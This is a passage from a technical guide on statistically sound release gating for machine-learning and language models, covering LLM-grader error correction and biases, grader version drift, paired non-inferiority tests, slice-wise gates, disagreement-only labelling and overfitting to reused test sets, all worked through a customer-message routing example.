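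The shop can limit these problems by having staff read a few dozen replies before settling the rubric, then relabel the early ones. It should also mix replies from the candidate and incumbent models in random order and hide which model wrote each. If a rater becomes stricter halfway through, the change affects both models about equally.

### Correcting for grader error

The shop's grader passes 84% of the replies in the table, although staff call 88.9% of them good. If the team knows the grader's two rates, it can work backwards from the grader's pass rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

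true pass rate = (grader's pass rate + share of bad rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good accepted + share of bad rejected − 1)

Suppose the grader also passes 84% of 2,000 new, unlabelled replies from the candidate. The estimated share of good replies is (0.84 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.64 ÷ 0.72, or 88.9%. The formula works because the grader passes 92% of the good replies and 20% of the bad ones, so its overall pass rate is 84% only if 88.9% of the replies are good.

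This grader understates quality when more than about 71% of replies are good and overstates it when fewer are. If only half were good, it would pass 56%. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 5 points would appear as 3.6.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the 92% and 80% are also estimates from a sample. If they came from 100 good and 100 bad labelled replies, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% range of about 7 points either side of 88.9%. Without the correction, the range would be only 1.6 points either side of 84% and would miss the true value.

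Anthropic advises teams to prefer many automatically graded questions to fewer hand-graded ones. A larger test reduces sampling error but does little about the grader's mistakes. Grading 20,000 replies instead of 2,000 would narrow the range only from 7.0 points to 6.7. If staff labelled 200 random replies from the candidate and ignored the grader, the range would be about 4.4 points. With a grader this inaccurate, the correction saves work mainly if the shop can reuse the same labels for many candidates.

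Reusing labels across models is risky, because a grader may make different errors on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two model graders put it about 12 points behind, and applying one shared correction to both models put it 22 to 33 points behind. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error.

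Labelling a separate sample for each model helps but isn't always enough. With the formula above, the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and refines them with the grader's verdicts. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when the grader is this poor.

### Measured biases

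Many graders change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models from 2024 compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The two orders gave different winners 55.4% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found an average error of 31.4% across eight graders when it swapped the order, and even the most stable grader had an error of 24.4%. The direction of the bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second both times in 794 of the 908 verdicts affected by order, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 68 of 142.

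Soumik found almost no position bias, but measured it on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small graders on pairs of different texts and found the bias mostly where the texts were close in quality. This is a problem for launch tests, because a candidate is often a slightly changed version of the incumbent. Swapping the order cancels the bias, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also turns some real preferences into ties.

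To measure the effects of length and formatting, Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another 50, one used formatting such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share against it, so an unbiased grader would score 0.

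| Grader | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

People may find formatted text easier to read, which would explain only part of the graders' preference for it. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human raters chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

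Newer graders also give longer answers better marks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Some of the longer answers may have been better, and a doctors' review that could settle this is unfinished. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one remedy, a length-controlled win rate. To calculate it, teams fit a statistical model of the verdicts that includes length, then remove the length term.

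Ansari and colleagues also found that every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the answers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the difference by only 0.09 places, so the models were probably responding to style or content.

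Graders also favor answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, but graders still gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than graders from other families did. Text from the same family was more predictable to the grader, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the preference in GPT and Claude graders but not in Llama or Mistral graders.

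Objective criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal and colleagues used rules that code can check, such as "no commas", and found that some graders were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that broke a rule if they had written it themselves. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

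If the shop is choosing between a GPT candidate and a Claude incumbent, it should therefore use a grader from a third model family or a panel of graders. If the two models being compared come from the same family, much of the bias probably cancels out.

### Freezing and replacing a grader

Suppose the current model scored 84% in March and a candidate to replace it scores 87% in June, but the team changed its grader in May. The 3-point gain might come entirely from the new grader. To compare the two models, the team has to use the same grader model version, instructions, rubric and settings for both.

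A newer grader isn't necessarily better or stricter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as graders, and found that only one change in size or release brought a robust improvement. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several graders score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient between versions 3.5 and 3.6, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the previous version's top picks changed.

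Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on a fixed set of examples of known quality, which takes about 200 calls. How a team should respond depends on what has changed.

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The grader no longer separates good from bad | Over half the scores are identical, or good and flawed examples score about the same | Don't use it |
| It ranks answers differently | The old and new versions agree less with each other than each does with itself on a second run | Regrade everything, or keep the old grader |
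| It is stricter or more lenient overall | Over 10% of examples move across the pass mark | Recalibrate the scores |

The thresholds are conventions, and a small test set can understate the change. With GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the 48 test examples crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of a larger pool. Recalibration reduced the larger pool's share to 19%, which could still change a launch decision. When the shop replaces its grader, it is safest to regrade the saved answers of both the candidate and the incumbent.

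A supplier may also change a hosted grader without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by regularly regrading a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. When Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method caught the change in all 60 runs. The same check works for graders that score replayed traffic.

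## When does a candidate count as matching or beating the current model?

The shop's candidate sends 90.8% of the 2,000 held-out messages to the right team, and the current model sends 90.0%. To act on that gap, the shop needs a rule for how good the candidate must be and how much to allow for chance in which messages ended up in the test.

### Fixed thresholds and comparisons with the incumbent

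Google tells teams to use both a fixed threshold, such as 88% accuracy, and a comparison with the current model. The fixed threshold stops small losses from adding up over several versions, and the comparison catches sudden drops, such as those caused by a bug. If a broken input field lowers accuracy from 90.0% to 88.5%, the candidate still clears the 88% threshold, so only the comparison catches the drop.

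A fixed threshold means little once the test data no longer resemble live traffic. Google advises updating the data then and keeping the same threshold. The new messages may be harder, so the shop should rescore the current model on them too. If the current model drops from 90% to 87%, it fails the threshold too, and rejecting a candidate that scores 87.5% would leave customers with a slightly worse model.

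### How a pipeline applies the gate

TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's open-source software for building machine learning pipelines, has a component called Evaluator that applies both conditions. It scores the candidate and a baseline model on the same data. If the candidate meets the team's conditions, Evaluator marks it as "blessed", which allows another component, Pusher, to send the model to production. The table explains the sample configuration in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*.

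| Setting | Value in the sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Binary accuracy | Counts the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right |
| Fixed threshold | At least 0.5 | Blocks a candidate with accuracy below 50% |
| Change threshold | −0.0000000001 | Blocks a candidate less accurate than the baseline, apart from rounding error |
| Slices | All the data, and each starting hour of a trip | Applies both thresholds to every slice |
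| Baseline | The latest blessed model | Sets the comparison; the first run has no baseline and skips it |

Teams can also set the change threshold as a ratio of the two scores. According to TensorFlow's *model validations*, the output for a failed candidate lists the measure, the threshold and the observed value, so engineers can see which condition blocked it. The setting that compares candidates with the latest blessed model needs care after a rollback, because that model is the one the team has just withdrawn.

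The sample configuration compares two scores without allowing for chance. On 2,000 messages, with models that differ as often as the shop's do, a candidate that is really 0.5 points worse than the incumbent would pass the overall comparison nearly one time in five, and an equally good candidate would fail it nearly half the time. If the shop also sliced its messages by hour, an equally good candidate would almost never pass, because it would have to match or beat the incumbent in all 24 slices.

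### Setting the margin before seeing the results

A less strict gate allows a small loss, up to a set margin. The team has to record the margin before it sees any results, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that gives the answer it wants. For example, if the data can't rule out a loss of 0.9 points, the team could pass the candidate by setting the margin at 1 point. A configuration file in version control is a good place to record the margin, since the file's history shows who set it and when.

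*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify decides whether a change passes a live experiment. A written rule specifies which measures must improve and which must not fall by more than a margin, and applying it to the results gives a recommendation to ship or not. Without such a rule, the researchers argue, teams in the same company apply different standards, and nobody can work out how often the company makes the wrong decision.

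The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. For the shop, 0.5 points means one more misrouted message in every 200. That might be acceptable for a candidate that costs half as much to run, but not for one with no other advantage. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, warn against choosing a margin to suit the uncertainty in the results of a model the team already wants to release. The shop chooses 0.5 points.

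### The shop's comparison, worked in full

Both models scored the same 2,000 messages, so the shop can count how often they were right or wrong together.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,752 | 48 | 1,800 |
| Incumbent wrong | 64 | 136 | 200 |
| Total | 1,816 | 184 | 2,000 |

A paired comparison gives each message a difference: +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (64 − 48) ÷ 2,000, or 0.8 points. The standard error measures how much this average would typically vary from one sample of messages to another:

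standard error = √[(share of messages where only one model is right − gain²) ÷ number of messages]

The standard error here is √[(0.056 − 0.008²) ÷ 2,000], or 0.53 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the gain minus 1.645 standard errors: 0.8 − 0.87, or −0.07 points. In repeated tests, a bound calculated this way would lie below the true gain about 95% of the time.

The lower bound is above −0.5, so the candidate passes a non-inferiority test with a 0.5-point margin. The bound is also below zero, so the shop has not shown that the candidate is better.

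McNemar's test compares the models using only the 112 messages that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each would be expected to get about 56 of these right. The actual split was 64 to 48, which gives a test statistic of (64 − 48)² ÷ 112, or 2.29, and a p-value of about 0.13. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

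If the shop had only the two totals, without the paired results, and treated them as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.908 × 0.092) ÷ 2,000], or 0.93 points. The lower bound would then be −0.73, and the candidate would fail both the non-inferiority test and the test for being better. The standard error is larger for separate samples because one might happen to contain harder messages, which can't happen when both models read the same ones.

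The strength of the evidence also depends on how many messages only one model gets right. All three candidates in the table gain 0.8 points.

| Only candidate right | Only incumbent right | Standard error | Lower bound | Within 0.5 points? | Shown to be better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.47 | Yes | Yes |
| 64 | 48 | 0.53 | −0.07 | Yes | No |
| 116 | 100 | 0.73 | −0.41 | Yes | No |

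The shop shouldn't make too much of the difference between a "yes" and a "no" when the result is this close. If one of the 48 messages had gone the other way, the split would have been 65 to 47, the lower bound would have been +0.03, and the candidate would have counted as better under the one-sided rule.

### How many examples the test needs

The candidate passed the non-inferiority test partly because it scored higher than the incumbent. With 2,000 messages, a candidate has to get about 8 more messages right than the incumbent for the test to rule out a loss of 0.5 points. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would do this only about 24% of the time.

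To find how many messages would give an equal candidate a fair chance, the shop can use a standard formula for paired data, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models. For a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of passing, it becomes:

examples = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of messages where only one model is right ÷ margin²

With a 5.6% share, showing that an equally good model is within 0.5 points of the current one takes about 13,850 messages. Showing that it is within 1 point takes about 3,460, because doubling the margin cuts the number of messages needed to a quarter. Without pairing, the 0.5-point test would need about 44,500 messages for each model.

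Pairing reduces the number of examples the shop needs by more than usual. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer examples than the unpaired one. Common sample-size calculators can mislead because many assume separate samples and give the number of examples for each sample. In one case Kotawala worked through, the right answer was 1,028 examples, but multiplying the output of three widely used tools by a simple correction for pairing gave 515, and a test that small would miss many real differences.

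Even large benchmarks can be too small to compare models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it couldn't reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten. The number of such pairs rose to six when the analysis allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

### Three release rules

Zhang, Wu and Qian distinguish three rules that a team could use with the same data and the same margin.

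| Rule | Ship the candidate if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | gain ≥ −margin | The measured loss is within the margin |
| No detected harm | gain + 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin | The data don't prove a loss beyond the margin |
| Non-inferiority | gain − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin | The data rule out a loss beyond the margin |

The shop's candidate passes under every rule when tested on all 2,000 messages, but the rules give different results on small slices. Suppose 200 of the messages are in Spanish, and the shop has set a margin of 1 point for that slice. The incumbent alone is right on 12 of them, and the candidate alone is right on 6. The candidate is therefore 3 points worse, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

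The upper bound is −3 + 3.5, or about +0.5 points. This is above −1, so the model ships under the no-detected-harm rule. The lower bound is −3 − 3.5, or about −6.5 points. This is below −1, so the model does not ship under the non-inferiority rule. With only 18 informative messages, these bounds are rough, but neither is close to −1. The candidate looks worse in Spanish, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to one more misrouted message in every 15.

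The no-detected-harm rule is easier to pass when a team collects less data, because the standard error is larger. Zhang, Wu and Qian give the example of a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, tested with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. A team would ship it 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule and about 0.08% of the time under the non-inferiority rule. A team that reports "no significant regression" has often applied the no-detected-harm rule without choosing to.

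### Requiring every slice to pass

If the shop wants protection for each language and each type of complaint, it can run the non-inferiority test on every slice and ship only if all of them pass. Zhang, Wu and Qian explain why this rule doesn't need the stricter standard per test that is usual when running many tests. The stricter standard is usually needed because with 32 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be expected to pass by luck alone.

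If the candidate is too much worse in Spanish, the team can ship it by mistake only if it passes the Spanish test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass on the other slices too cannot raise that chance. This holds for any number of slices, even if their results are related. A correction for multiple tests is necessary when any single success is enough, for example when a team ships if at least one of ten measures improves, or tests many candidates and releases any that passes.

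Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 20,000 launches of a candidate that was 2.2 points worse than the current model in one slice and 8 points better in every other slice. The candidate counted as harmful because the 2.2-point drop exceeded the margin of 2 points. Each slice had 512 examples. The table shows how often each rule led to the candidate's release.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
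| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule got worse with more slices because it included the usual correction for multiple tests. With that correction, each test needs stronger evidence to count as significant, and the rule stops a launch only when a result is significant.

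The 99.7% figure is for a candidate only 0.2 points past the margin, which is hard to detect and not very damaging to miss. In the same setting, though, a candidate that loses 5 points in one of the 32 slices would still pass about a third of the time. More data per slice would help, but it would not fix the rule's basic flaw.

Passing every slice also doesn't guarantee an overall improvement. Given enough data, a candidate that is 0.5 points worse in every language could pass if the margin allows a 1-point drop in each. If the shop wants the average to hold steady or rise, it has to test that separately.

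### The cost of refusing good models

The non-inferiority rule protects users by blocking any candidate without enough evidence, so it also blocks many good ones. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a candidate that was 1 point better in every slice, again with a 2-point margin and 512 examples per slice. The gate released it about 96% of the time with one slice, 70% with eight and only 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it released the candidate every time, even with 32 slices. With the unnecessary correction for slice count, the gate with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice would never have released this better model in 20,000 trials.

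Good candidates fail the gate because each slice is another chance to fail by bad luck. Schultzberg and colleagues show that Spotify's live experiments have the same problem, and that teams must plan for a higher chance of passing each test. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To have at least an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs a 98% chance of passing each one.

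The shop would need many messages to do this. Suppose it has eight slices with a 1-point margin in each, and the two models differ as often within each slice as they do overall. The shop would then need about 7,300 messages per slice, or 58,000 in total, to give a candidate that equals the current model an 80% chance of passing all eight.

The shortage can be severe on real data. Zhang, Wu and Qian trained small models to read handwritten digits and treated each of the ten digits as a slice, with a margin of 3 points. They tested two updates to the incumbent. Further training on only the digits 0 to 4 cut average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%, while further training on all ten digits raised it to 95.9%. They then blended the old and new models in search of a good candidate. In all ten runs, five for each update, the gate kept the incumbent.

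Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. The researchers used a very cautious bound that holds for any pattern of scores, and with 36 images its uncertainty was about 41 points. To pass, a candidate would have needed to improve by about 38 points on each digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already over 90% accurate. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would have taken about 6,658 images per digit. The less cautious formula the shop uses would need far fewer, but 36 would still be too few, because the uncertainty would be about 6 points if the models differed on 5% of the images. The experiment shows that the gate falls back safely, but not that it can approve a useful upgrade.

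A low chance of approving good models also makes it more likely that a released model is harmful. The 5% limit applies to each harmful candidate tested, so the share of released models that are harmful can be higher. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are harmful, just past the margin, and 10 are good. The gate might pass 4 or 5 of the harmful ones. If it passes good candidates only 24% of the time, it passes 2 or 3 of those, so most released models are harmful. With an 80% chance of passing good candidates, it would pass 8 of them.

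The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the router sends a few more messages to the wrong team, staff can forward them, and the shop can return to the current model within minutes. A point estimate on minor slices, followed by a careful trial on live traffic, may then be enough. For a model that approves refunds or handles fraud complaints, a non-inferiority test on those slices is justified, along with the labelling it requires. The shop can let only a few slices block a launch and just track the rest.

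Keeping the current model is a safe fallback only if that model is still good enough. Small losses accepted at each release add up, so Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest also comparing each candidate with a fixed older model, or limiting the total loss allowed across a series of releases.

### Labelling only the disagreements

These tests need much less labelling than they appear to. If both models send a message to the same team, they are both right or both wrong, so the message adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. The shop can run both models on unlabelled messages, which takes little compute, and ask staff to label only the messages where the models disagree.

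In the example, the models gave different answers on the 112 messages that only one of them got right. Suppose they also chose different wrong teams on 30 of the 136 messages that both got wrong. Staff would then need to label only the 142 messages on which the models disagreed, instead of all 2,000, to get the same paired result. At the same rate of disagreement, they would need to label fewer than 1,000 of the 13,850 messages required for a 0.5-point margin.

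Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this idea into a two-step test, the first step of which needs no labels. Two models' accuracies can't differ by more than the share of messages on which they disagree, so if the data show that this share is below the margin, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the second step labels a random selection of the disagreements and weights them to represent the rest. If staff label half of the disagreements, for example, each labeled one counts twice. The method's bounds are wider than those in the shop's calculation so that a team can check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

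Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, using a main margin of 1 point. Of the 1,672 tests in which the new model deserved to pass, 56% finished without any labels. In the 163 such tests with more disagreement, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when messages were labelled at random. It also flagged the new model in 651 of the 660 tests where that model was at least 2 points worse, and never flagged a model that was no worse.

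The 56% figure depends on the kind of updates in the study. Most involved retraining or compressing a simple classifier, and for several types of update the old and new versions typically disagreed on fewer than one example in 1,000. A shop whose models disagree on 7% of messages would always reach the labelling step. The language models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and only classified text. After further training, the old and new versions of these models disagreed on up to 31% of examples.

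The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether an update is harmful. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision left accuracy almost unchanged in the study, but another form of compression, which simplified the classifier's weights, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points. Someone has to check which model is right when they disagree.

The method has other limits:

- It doesn't cover open-ended answers, because two differently worded replies can be equally good and a grader can score identical replies differently.
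- Staff must choose which disagreements to label before they know how each one turned out. If they pick messages that customers complained about, the result will be biased.
- If traffic changes during the test, the bounds can be wrong more often than promised. In simulations with sudden bursts of change, this happened in 15.9% of runs instead of the intended 5% or less. Restarting the calculation at regular intervals reduced the error rate to 6.5% of intervals.
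- Labels on disagreements measure the difference between the models but not the accuracy of either. The shop still needs a random labelled sample to check its fixed threshold of 88%.

### Repeated answers and related questions

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, which adds a second source of chance to the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation that comes from the choice of questions from the variation between answers to the same question. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the variation between answers:

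variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between answers ÷ answers per question) ÷ number of questions

In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less because they don't reduce the variation between questions.

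Having each model answer every question several times can make a comparison much more sensitive when both models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, once the comparison was paired, variation between answers to the same question was usually the larger source of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and adding repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, so the reductions may differ when a grader scores the replies.

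The team has to average the repeats for each question before it calculates the standard error. If the shop asks 2,000 questions ten times each and treats the results as 20,000 independent examples, the standard error will be too small. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. A lower temperature tests the model under conditions that users won't see, and it can increase the variation between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

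Related questions also make a test less precise. Suppose the shop's 2,000 messages are really 500 complaints, each translated into four languages. If both models treat all four versions alike, the test contains only 500 independent pieces of evidence. With the same scores, the standard error doubles from 0.53 to 1.06 points, the lower bound falls from −0.07 to −0.94, and the candidate fails the non-inferiority test it had passed.

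Most cases fall between full independence and exact repetition. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds up the differences within each group of related questions before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √[sum over groups of (sum of (difference − average difference) within the group)²] ÷ number of questions

If the differences between the models' scores tend to have the same sign within a group, their sums are large and the standard error grows. If the differences are unrelated, the standard error stays about the same. Miller measured the effect on the standard errors of single scores, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.62 with clustering and 0.86 without. On RACE-H, another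 reading test, it hardly changed.

Software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes clustered standard errors and sample-size planning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to more than two models. The team still has to tell the software which questions belong together. At the shop, a group might consist of translations of one complaint, messages from one customer, or test cases written from one template.

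Standard errors can be too small for other reasons as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. It also describes a check that compares two sets of answers from the same model. The shop can run the incumbent twice and treat the second run as the candidate. The true difference is zero, so if repeated runs often show a significant gain or loss, the shop's standard error is too small.

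## What goes wrong when the same test data are used again and again?

The router calculations so far assumed that the shop tested only one candidate, once. Most teams train many versions, score them all on the same held-out set and choose the one with the best score. That version's score is then partly due to luck, an effect known as selection bias.

### The best of 20 equal candidates

Suppose the shop trains 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent. On 2,000 messages, each measured gain has a standard error of 0.53 points, so some candidates look better and some look worse by chance. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top scorer would show a gain of about 1 point (1.87 × 0.53). Its lower bound would be about +0.1, and the shop would announce an improvement that does not exist. The 0.8-point gain of the shop's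 actual candidate would be unremarkable if it were the highest of 20 such results.

Real candidates learn from similar data and make many of the same errors, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If half of the variation were common to all 20, the best one would show a gain of about 0.7 points.

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated the same problem with harmful candidates. Each was 2.05 points worse than the incumbent, just past the allowed margin of 2 points, and the test had 2,048 examples. When a team searched 100 of them and released any that passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, it released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates (a Bonferroni correction) cut this to 3.0%. The candidates' errors were independent, so a search among similar models would go wrong less often.

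The correction makes it harder for good models to pass. With 20 candidates, the shop would need a measured lead of about 1.5 points, instead of 0.9, to call one better. It can avoid this higher threshold by choosing the best candidate on separate development data and testing only that model on the held-out set. It can also test the candidates in an order set beforehand and stop at the first one that fails.

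### BRIDGE: choosing on some data and judging on the rest

Setting data aside for the final test leaves fewer examples for choosing. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes a gate that uses every example for both purposes, but never judges a candidate on the examples that selected it. It works in four steps:

1. Split 1,800 labelled examples into three equal parts, called folds.
2. Choose the best candidate on two folds and compare it with the incumbent on the third. Repeat until each fold has served once as the judge, then pool the results.
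3. Draw 20,000 random resamples of the pooled results, a method called the bootstrap, and find the gain that 95% of them exceed.
4. Accept the update only if this lower bound is above half a point. Then choose again using all 1,800 examples, and deploy the winner.

The half-point here is a minimum gain, whereas the margin in a non-inferiority test is the largest loss allowed. The deployed model can also differ from the models tested at the gate, because the last step selects a model again.

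For yes-or-no tasks, the gate usually chose among 173 candidates, which changed the incumbent's cut-off for a "yes" or mixed in other models. Sunaryono scored every accepted update on a large separate set and counted it as a false improvement if it was no better than the incumbent. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of updates were false improvements under the rule of accepting any measured gain, compared with 1.1% under BRIDGE. On 12 clinical tasks, the rate fell from 20.0% to zero, with 1,199 updates accepted.

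Small gains were more likely to be false than large ones. Across five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of the updates that the simple rule accepted on a gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% for gains above 2 points. Sunaryono noticed this pattern after designing the study, so it describes the results and was not a prediction that the study tested.

The gate also rejects many good updates. The table compares five rules on the 11 new datasets.

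| Rule | False improvements among accepted updates | Accepted updates that really gained over half a point, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | 19.1% | 59.5 |
| Choose on half the data, judge on the other half | 3.2% | 16.2 |
| Choose on two thirds, judge on one third | 1.3% | 13.4 |
| Corrected t-test that repeats the choice in each split | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 24.9 |

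BRIDGE rejected more than half of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule accepted here. Across the five collections, it kept between 34% and 80% of such updates. BRIDGE made better use of the same labels than a single split did. The corrected t-test kept more good updates than BRIDGE, and its slightly higher false-improvement rate could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from the bootstrap bound. On the 11 new datasets, a version that chose and judged candidates on the same data but kept the bound and the minimum gain had a rate of 2.7%, not significantly different from BRIDGE's. Separating the data made more difference in a larger search of 11,249 candidates on another 11 datasets, where the same-data version's rate was 9.2% and BRIDGE's was 3.4%.

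The clinical result of zero is weaker than it looks. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically significant when the analysis treated each source as one unit. The incumbent also used a standard 50% cut-off that did not suit the clinical measure, so part of the gain came from correcting that cut-off. All the evidence comes from tests on tabular data, not language models.

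### How scores reveal the test set

BRIDGE evaluates one update at a time. Over months of testing, developers learn something about the test set from each reported score and can use it when they build the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how extensively competitors can use this information on Kaggle, a website where people submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

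A competitor submits sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that match more than half of the hidden labels, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random submissions, the combined guesses would score about 58% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other data. A team that keeps every small change that raises its test score is doing a milder version of this.

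Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old best. It also rounds each new score to the nearest step. If the shop's best score is 90.0% and the step is half a point, a candidate that scores 90.3% is reported as 90.0%, and one that scores 90.8% is reported as 91.0%. Developers learn little from a failed attempt, and the reported score can rise only a limited number of times.

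The guarantee limits the gap between the best reported score and the true accuracy of the best model so far. With k submissions and n labels, the worst-case error is at most on the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow like √(k ÷ n). For the shop's 2,000 messages, the Ladder's bound is about 18 percentage points after 100 submissions and 20 after 10,000, ignoring constants. The bound hardly grows with more submissions, but it is far too loose to support a decision based on a half-point difference.

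Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It requires a gain of more than one standard error in a paired comparison. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

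The protection weakens if one person uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose teams share results should therefore keep a single best score for all the teams.

### Budgeting the uses of a test set

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that limits each test set to a fixed number of uses. The team specifies its release condition, the error it can tolerate and the number of models it expects to test, and the system calculates how many labels it needs. When the uses run out, an alarm signals that a new test set is needed, and developers receive the old one for tuning.

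The calculation counts the possible histories of feedback:

labels = ln(possible histories ÷ allowed chance of error) ÷ (2 × tolerance²)

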